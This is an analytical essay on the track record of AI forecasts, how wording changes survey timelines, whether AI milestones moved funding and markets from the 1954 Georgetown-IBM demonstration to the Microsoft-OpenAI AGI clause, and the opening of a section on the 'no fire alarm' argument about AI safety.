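Modern forecasters usually give a probability, which allows finer grading than a date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* grades the 38 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI. Four of the outcomes, with the probability each group had given them, were:

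| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise is weak evidence, since an event with a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 tries. But the misses were all in the same direction. For someone who in 2022 thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI, the olympiad result alone favours the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but that assumes the results were independent, and they all happened because language models improved faster than people expected.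 The fair figure is well below 65, though it still favours the experts.

Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters scored about the same. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters who underestimated AI were therefore not cautious about every technology.

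Two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat extending the trend. This comparison somewhat overstates how good the rules are, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a milestone with a past record gives forecasters a trend to extend, and most people would have done well to use it.

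The tournament's designers had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views deserved trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero.

### One year ahead

Forecasters do better over a year. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 who took part:

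| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple chores on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
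| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and reasonably close on two others, but it missed on Cybench. Some participants expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test, and others called the benchmark hard without extrapolating its trend. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than the table suggests, because OpenAI announced o3's 24% score while the survey was open.

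The participants did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected about half the revenue that came in and about three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The three companies' actual total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But the participants also underestimated growth. They assumed revenue would triple at most, which would have brought that total to only $19.2 billion, and it grew almost fivefold in a year.

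These people differed from the general public. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They overestimated how much other people would worry about technology, perhaps because they and their friends worried about it.

The survey also shows why checking milestones often fails to settle bigger disagreements. Participants who expected such machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but neither group was significantly more accurate. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that useful general AI is decades away. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who at one point had a median date for AGI of around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ mainly over what the benchmarks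 mean, so next year's scores may well be consistent with both views.

### The record up to autumn 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasters underestimated AI progress in the 18 months before October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, followed by experts. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

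Todd was more bullish than most but still underestimated progress on several questions. He expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026, but models passed that a year early. He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% by the end of 2025. He says his forecasts were too low because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often split the difference, and because he thought too much in percentage points. In his view, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

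Forecasts of FrontierMath scores depend heavily on how the trend is extended. The best score rose from 2.0% to 40.7% in about a year, and a straight line through those two points gives about 70% by September 2026. But a percentage cannot pass 100, so a better method is to extend the odds of solving a problem, which rose 34-fold, from about 0.02 to 0.69. Continuing at that rate for nine more months gives odds of about 9.6, or 91%. The actual best score was 94%. However, it is easy to choose the right curve after seeing the result, and two points are very few to fit one to.

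Forecasts of faster progress have a better record, though not on every measure. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. But the scenario, like the AI Digest participants, underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

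Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he covers a period when AI advanced unusually fast, so anyone who had kept predicting fast progress would look good. A check on an older set of forecasts reached a milder verdict. In 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those dates with events up to 2023 and judged them "just right" overall, though large errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The researchers expected a machine to write a high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT was doing it in 2022. They also expected machines to be folding laundry and winning at the video game Angry Birds by about 2022, and neither had happened. The blog Planned Obsolescence, which looked only at language models, concluded in 2023 that most experts had been surprised.

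Most forecasters give ranges that are too narrow, whether they expect fast or slow progress. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the AI security researcher Carlini reports asking his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. One question was what share of the field the best AI would beat in a major programming contest by 2027. Readers could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0% to 100%, but so many of their ranges failed to overlap that at most half could be right, whatever the result.

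### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. Its October 2023 survey got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts for two descriptions of full automation, each given to a different part of the sample. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

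| Wording | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2116 |

These two years should be almost the same, because an occupation is a set of tasks, and machines that are better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap comes largely from how people interpret the question. One reason is probably that participants who got the second version were first asked to give dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which would remind them of hard cases. People may also think of a job as more than its tasks, including responsibility and trust, although the question asked only about what machines could do.

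The effect also appeared in the 2016 survey, which used the same two versions. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, and at all jobs within about 120 years. The 120-year figure depends on how the answers are analysed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median individual answer of 100 years. The higher figure comes from fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that this takes several judgement calls.

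A question's wording matters less when surveys repeat it every year, because the change in answers is then informative. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Either date alone is not very informative, but the shift toward earlier dates is clear in both forecasts.

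AI Impacts' newer report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers a 2024 survey and sums up its results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But researchers' forecast for solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, moved slightly later. In 2023 they put it 27 years away, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. By Todd's account, the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved less than two years after that survey.

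The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

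Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 divided by 0.8). The conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the even-odds date is around 2057. A reader who takes the headline "AGI by 2050" to mean even odds by that year is therefore about seven years too early, even if they define AGI as the experts did.

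Six months later, Digg reported that Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg's term means roughly an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. This is a much lower bar than beating nine out of ten professionals in every desk occupation, and it has no limit on cost. The panel's median and Legg's date are more than 20 years apart. Part of that gap comes from the different definitions, part from comparing a panel of experts with one company founder, and part may come from six months of news. Separating these causes would take a survey that put each definition to a comparable group of people, as Grace and colleagues did with tasks and occupations. Legg has given forecasts centred on 2028 since about 2011.

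### A question that is hard to close

Since January 2020, the forecasting website Metaculus has been asking when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote the question to avoid vague talk of AGI. A system has to meet four conditions:

- It passes a conversation test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, for which programs competed in text alone.
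- It scores at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences such as "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must know which object is too big.
- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explores all 24 rooms of it within 100 hours of play.

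In 2020 these tests seemed to cover a sensible range of abilities, and machines have since passed most of them. In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported on a post by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the conversation test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

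The question can still stay open because it requires one system to do all four, and Mollick's list names three systems. Each condition also has restrictions. GPT-4 learned from a large part of the web, which probably contains more than ten SAT exams. A program built for such games beat the 1984 video game years ago, but with far more than 100 hours of practice. A current language model might well meet that condition, given how GPT-6 Astra did on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But someone has to run the test, and a company has little to gain from doing so just to settle a question on a website.

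Adding conditions delays the date even without such catches. If each of four unrelated conditions has an 80% chance of being met by some year, the chance of all four is only 41%. Real abilities tend to develop together, so the true chance lies between 41% and 80%, but it cannot be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest condition alone. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, also combines several conditions in one scenario for 2030, in which AI writes prize-winning novels, compresses years of research into days, outdoes every software engineer and finds cures for cancer. The average expert gave it 23%, though a critic objected that this summary had misreported the answers. Even a correct figure would be hard to use, because it wouldn't show which part the experts doubted.

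The Loebner condition has caused the most trouble. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four because it was the only one in which an opponent tries to make the machine fail. That looked right then, but the order of difficulty turned out to be different. The contest ended in 2019 with the silver medal unclaimed. Had it continued, its judges would eventually have awarded or refused the medal, which would have answered this part of the question. The question's terms refer to a test of the same type, so it outlived the contest, but people now argue about which tests are similar enough. Jones and Bergen's games lasted five or fifteen minutes, while Metaculus administrators have pointed out that judges in the old contests put Winograd schemas to the programs, which suggests that the administrators want tougher questioning than students' small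 talk.

A narrower Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, depended on the same medal. By December 2024 it had drawn 791 forecasters, closed to new forecasts at 60%, and was waiting for a result. AI Digest had similar trouble when it asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI that persuades people. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, and the question ended without an answer. A question that relies on an institution's contest or label can fail if the institution changes or drops it.

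Under the main question's terms, a system can qualify by demonstration or by a credible statement from its developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. Microsoft and OpenAI planned something similar for AGI. A panel is a reasonable solution, but forecasters are then partly predicting how three people will vote.

Forecasters seem to be aware of this. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 7 February 2027 in June 2025 and 17 October 2027 that autumn. On 26 October 2026 it was 3 September 2027, with the middle half of forecasts running from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The median had therefore moved seven months later over sixteen months in which AI won olympiad gold and scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The lower end of the range had already passed, so forecasters gave a 25% chance that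 a system meeting all four conditions existed by September 2026 and that nobody had yet ruled on it, which is a matter of judging and has little to do with AI.

Metaculus also has a harder question on "general AI", whose median was 8 November 2030. The two medians are three years apart, although the titles differ only by the word "weakly". Readers who see either date quoted as "when forecasters expect AGI" cannot tell which set of conditions it refers to.

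### Forecasting what follows

Even with these problems, milestones have been good for forecasting. Without FrontierMath or the olympiad, Todd could not have shown that he was wrong, and the superforecasters would have had only a general impression that nobody could check, instead of a 2.3% forecast. Vague forecasts of "transformative" AI can't be checked this way. The main drawback is that people then treat a forecast of a score as a forecast of the ability the score is meant to measure.

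On Metaculus, the forecast for one AI benchmark covers a much narrower range than the forecast for employment after AGI. By October 2026, 755 people had forecast the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 before 2027, and the middle half of their answers fell between 94.4% and 98.3%. Another question, with 28 forecasters, asks what share of Americans will have jobs five years after AGI. The middle half of that forecast ran from 17.7% to 55.6%, compared with about 60% today. The employment question matters far more to most people, but forecasters have hardly any record from which to answer it.

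Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026. But a forecast of little change is usually safe over a year or two, which is also why the no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament. Such a forecast would have failed for revenue, which was following a trend that almost everybody underestimated.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows that a run of milestones may do little to change people's view of AI's consequences. It asks panelists to rate AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rating from experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Meanwhile, their benchmark forecasts were going out of date almost as soon as they made them. They expected models to reach about 3.4 hours on METR's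 time horizon by the end of 2026. Time horizon here means the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes 80% of the time. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

The experts were not necessarily being stubborn, since a rise in scores gave them little reason to change their forecasts if they had already expected it. But nobody can tell whether they had unless they say beforehand how much a given result would change their forecasts.

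A few studies ask forecasters in advance how much reaching a milestone would change their estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts said 20% and superforecasters said 8%. In scenarios where AI does better than human researchers on month-long research projects, the estimate rose to 18%. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, since the experts were already above 18%. The superforecasters in effect committed themselves to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for that milestone, the increase in odds from 8% to 18%, before anyone knew whether it would be reached.

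This is the most useful way to combine a milestone with a forecast, but hardly anyone does it. If the milestone arrives, a reader can compare the 2.5 with what forecasters do and spot an overreaction or an excuse. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, and could make such estimates cheaply and in large numbers. We don't yet know whether they are good at conditional questions. Conditional forecasts can be scored only if their condition comes true, so most never will be.

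## Do milestones move money?

Governments and investors commit money based on forecasts that nobody can check for years, and a famous result is a natural moment to do it. Money has followed AI milestones many times, but in several of the best-known cases it was already coming or went to someone else.

### Russian sentences in New York

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated their joint translation system at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reports that the demonstration made front pages across the United States, and he thinks the field has probably never had more influential publicity.

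The program stored 250 word stems and endings and six rules. For example, the stem *ugl-* can belong to the Russian word for "angle" or "coal", and the program checked the ending to choose between them. Leon Dostert, who led the project at Georgetown, said that machines might be translating in important subjects within "five, perhaps three, years", and that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

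The demonstration was weak evidence for that forecast. Hutchins (2004) points out that the sentences included no negatives or questions. The team had also written dictionary entries specially for the sentences that were not about chemistry, which were the ones newspapers liked to print. A program could therefore have translated the demonstration sentences even if it could translate almost nothing else.

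Research on machine translation had started before the demonstration. Warren Weaver, an American mathematician, had proposed the idea in a 1949 memorandum that prompted research at several universities. MIT appointed a researcher in 1951. When MIT held a conference on the subject in June 1952, a Defense Department official told the participants that his department would probably fund projects.

ALPAC (1966), the report of a committee that reviewed the field for the US government, lists what federal agencies spent. The National Science Foundation gave MIT $18,700 nine months after the demonstration, and the Air Force spent $400,000 in the 1956 fiscal year and $1.5 million in 1959. But Georgetown got no official support until June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. The Central Intelligence Agency provided that money through the National Science Foundation, and by Hutchins's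 account Soviet interest seems to have prompted it. Soviet researchers had seen reports of the New York demonstration and had a similar prototype ready by early 1956. The demonstration may therefore have helped Georgetown mainly by attracting Soviet interest. *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown* (2016) also traces American work on machine translation partly to alarm over the growth of Soviet science.

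The Pentagon would probably have paid for some machine translation research anyway. The most likely effect of the 1954 Georgetown demonstration was that agencies spent more and asked fewer questions, because it made good translation look close. The newly funded Georgetown group examined the demonstration's method for a few months and then abandoned it.

### The committee that ended the funding

ALPAC put the government's total spending on machine translation at $19.8 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is more accurate for American research, because much of the military money seems to have gone into computer equipment.

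The committee asked whether machines would give government agencies cheaper, faster or better translations. It found no shortage of human translators. One federal service had about 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Documents that went through the Air Force's machine translation system took 109 days, largely because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards. Outside contractors took at least 65 days. In 1962, Georgetown's corrected machine translations cost more than ordinary human ones and took slightly longer.

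The 1954 demonstration later hurt machine translation. ALPAC printed twelve sentences from the demonstration after samples from four newer systems, and told readers that the older ones were more readable. It called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair because the 1954 program was built to handle a fixed set of sentences, while the newer systems were translating text they had not been prepared for.

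Some American funding had ended before ALPAC reported, although the report is usually blamed for ending it for about twenty years. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and projects at Harvard, Michigan and the University of Washington had also ended. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $560,000 in 1962, two years before the committee existed, although it jumped to $2 million in 1964. A few projects continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975. ALPAC probably turned a patchy decline into a general one, and it made the subject embarrassing to work on.

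### The Lighthill report

Britain stopped funding AI without a failed demonstration to prompt the decision. In September 1971 the chairman of the Science Research Council, which funded university research, wrote to James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids and aircraft noise. The council wanted an outsider's survey of AI. In the *Lighthill Report* (1972), Lighthill says he agreed to describe how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading its literature. He later claimed payment for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day.

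Lighthill thought computers had been useful in factory automation and in the study of the brain, but he was dismissive of the work between the two, which aimed at general-purpose robots and at intelligence for its own sake. He highly praised the best demonstration of the day, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which could follow typed English instructions about blocks in a simulated world. But it did not change his mind, and he added that "one swallow does not make a summer".

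Many histories treat Lighthill's report as a major cause of the slump in AI research that followed. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Agar also finds a motive in Lighthill's career, since Lighthill had always held that the best research stays close to practical problems.

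The report therefore looks more like a public justification for a decision the council was already leaning towards. It also became caught up in a quarrel at Edinburgh, the centre of British AI. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI there to flourish, partly by letting the university sideline Donald Michie, its best-known AI researcher. Reviewers that year recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests it had been short of both.

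### Deep Blue and IBM's shares

EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* repeats a popular claim that publicity from the 1997 match raised IBM's share price and added billions to the company's value. IBM's shares did rise that spring, but so did the American stock market. IBM also split its shares two for one that May, and investors often welcome a split.

IBM was worth roughly $80 billion when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so a rise of 2.5% would have added $2 billion. A large company's shares often move that much in a week for no obvious reason. Kasparov resigned the last game on a Sunday, so to support the claim that the win added billions to IBM's value, somebody would need to show that its shares beat those of similar companies when trading opened on Monday, and that the gain lasted. Without that comparison the claim is unproven, though the publicity may well have helped a little.

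### Public money after AlphaGo

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in Seoul ended on 15 March 2016. Two days later the South Korean government announced that it would put 1 trillion won, about $860 million, into AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

South Korea announced its five-year AI programme two days after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol ended, and governments normally take longer than that to design one. *Nature* reported at the time that it was unclear whether the money was new or had already been set aside for AI. The match almost certainly explains why the announcement came that week, but it is much harder to say whether South Korea spent more on AI because of it.

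China is the more famous case. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. According to the Computer History Museum, he argued that Lee Sedol's defeat led China to pour billions of dollars into AI research. Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI described the match to *The New York Times* in much the same way.

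The dates give reason to doubt that AlphaGo's match in Seoul prompted China's 2017 AI plan. The State Council had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before the match. In May 2016, several government departments issued a three-year plan for AI, which they could hardly have written from scratch in two months. Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) places the 2017 plan in this longer series of state technology policies.

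The sums were also smaller than people often assume. The 1 trillion yuan in the 2017 plan was a target for the size of China's core AI industry by 2030, not a research budget. In 2019, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that Chinese public spending on AI research and development in 2018 was probably a few billion dollars, well below the tens of billions that American commentators were quoting.

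The comparison with Sputnik may be more accurate than Lee intended. The United States had announced its own satellite programme in 1955, two years before Sputnik, and the shock made that effort much larger and more urgent. AlphaGo could easily have had a similar effect on China.

### How markets react to new models

Financial markets allow a better test, because prices move quickly and a researcher can compare the days around an event with ordinary days. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bonds, which give buyers no claim on AI companies' profits. A bond's yield is the annual return from holding it to maturity, and it rises when the price falls. In the simplest theory, investors who expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so they should want fewer bonds and yields should rise.

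The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The economists measured the change in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, then did the same with 30 days. To see what chance alone would produce, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same.

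Yields on some bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point and were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of that size raises the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 1%. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, the 15-day result had a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that random dates would produce a change that extreme about 4% of the time. The 30-day result had a p-value of 0.13, which is weak evidence.

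Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how the median forecast date for "general AI" on Metaculus changed. It moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13, and the fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. Bond investors and forecasters therefore seem to have been responding to some of the same news.

The fall in bond yields is puzzling because theory led people to expect a rise. Taken literally, the study's simplest model implies that the average release cut investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, whether utopia or extinction, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd for investors to become gloomier about growth whenever AI progress looked faster. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron suggest that faster growth raises tax revenue much more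 than government spending, which makes government debt safer and so more valuable. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of that debt. Another proposal is that AI will enrich wealthy households, who save a lot and want safe assets. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data cannot settle which explanation is right. An MIT Sloan article on the study mistakenly said that bond prices had fallen, when they had risen.

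The sample is small. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period contains only about 800, so many days fall in several windows. More than half the releases came in 2025. The paper assumes that the effects of nearby releases add up, which may be wrong. It also checks whether the releases coincided with other events that move bonds, such as central bank meetings and inflation reports. The result for the 17 releases still held at long maturities after this check.

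*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) poses a more serious problem. It covers 47 releases, including 23 open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, which suggests that investors may care about who will profit from AI, or that the release dates coincided with something else. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, which weakens the most persuasive part of Andrews and Farboodi's study. They reply that their results are similar when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two developers of open models.

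The evidence on shares is mixed as well. Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 index and the shares of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, mostly behaved as they did around random dates. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares the companies whose shares are most and least exposed to AI. The most exposed companies did about 1.1% better over the three days around 29 releases by leading developers, and about 0.3% better around 36 releases by other developers. Both studies could be right, since a 1% gain over three days would be hard to see in Nvidia's usual swings over several weeks.

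A model release isn't quite a milestone, either. The product, its price and its test scores all come out on the same day, so the market's reaction doesn't show which of them investors responded to.

### A contract that depended on AGI

The agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied money to a milestone. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would stop at AGI. OpenAI later said its own board would decide when AGI had been reached. Willison traced the AGI clause through the companies' statements until it disappeared.

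| Date | What depended on AGI | How the companies would know |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI's definition of AGI, which had no scoring rule |
| 2023, according to documents reported in December 2024 | The same | OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in total profits for early investors |
| October 2025 | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it |
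| April 2026 | Nothing | No decision needed |

The profit test required a forecast, not just a count of profits already earned, because the reported wording was about whether OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" the money. It also measured something other than AGI, since a company could earn $100 billion from a very good but narrow product, or build AGI and lose money on it because competitors had it too.

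From the start, OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI early, because doing so would have freed it from its obligations, whereas Microsoft did best if nobody ever declared AGI. The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but Microsoft and OpenAI announced the panel without naming its members or specifying a test for them to apply.

The October agreement also set dates for much of what had depended on AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived first. Its access to research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came sooner. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress, up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its licence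 through 2032 but lost exclusivity.

A contract that shares revenue until AGI is partly a bet on when AGI will arrive, which may be why this one was easier to sign than to keep. In April 2026, someone who expected AGI in 2028 would have expected about two more years of payments, while someone who expected it in 2050 would have expected about 24. Two companies with such different views can both think they have a good deal, but the disagreement becomes a problem when they have to settle the contract, or when one of them wants to sell shares to investors who need to know how long the payments will last.

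A milestone works much better in a contract when the event is easy to recognise. The Fredkin Prize paid out on 29 July 1997, less than three months after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, because nobody could dispute the result. But winning at chess was weak evidence of wider ability. Nobody has yet found a contract trigger for AGI that is both clear and important.

### Revenue or symbolic firsts

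Many investors would say that milestones matter little to them because they now look at what AI companies earn. They have a point. ALPAC and Lighthill both asked for practical results, and the most specific definition of AGI in the Microsoft contract was a sum of money. The largest one-day market reaction to an AI model also had more to do with cost than with a new capability. In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. R1 was not the first model of its kind, but it was cheap, and investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips.

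But current revenue cannot explain the prices investors pay. Microsoft valued its 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion in October 2025, which values the whole company at around $500 billion. That is more than 16 times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year, which was $30.4 billion. Investors who pay such prices are relying on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and milestones are part of the evidence for those forecasts.

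Revenue can also mislead, because a company can raise it by selling below cost or to buyers who depend on its money. In the October 2025 deal, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, its largest corporate shareholder. Those sales will count as Microsoft's revenue, but they are weaker evidence of demand for AI than equal sales to unconnected customers.

The event studies looked at model releases, so they don't settle the question. A direct test would compare how prices move when AI companies report revenue and after results that bring in no money by themselves, such as the olympiad gold medal or the Riemann proof. There are few such results so far, and several came within weeks of one another in autumn 2026, so their effects on prices will be hard to separate.

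## Do milestones make AI safety seem more urgent?

Reaching a famous milestone could also change how urgent people consider AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm or escaping human control. Some people in the field hope that a striking enough result will finally get governments to act. Others worry that the hype around each result will set off false alarms until the public stops listening. Yudkowsky has argued for years that no milestone, however impressive, will produce shared alarm.

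### The fire alarm argument

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how everyone else is reacting, so each sees only calm faces.

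Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is weak evidence of fire. Most alarms are false, so smoke coming from under a door is a better sign. But people leave when an alarm rings because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for doing so. He expects every sign of approaching AGI to be like the smoke, because somebody will always be able to explain it away.

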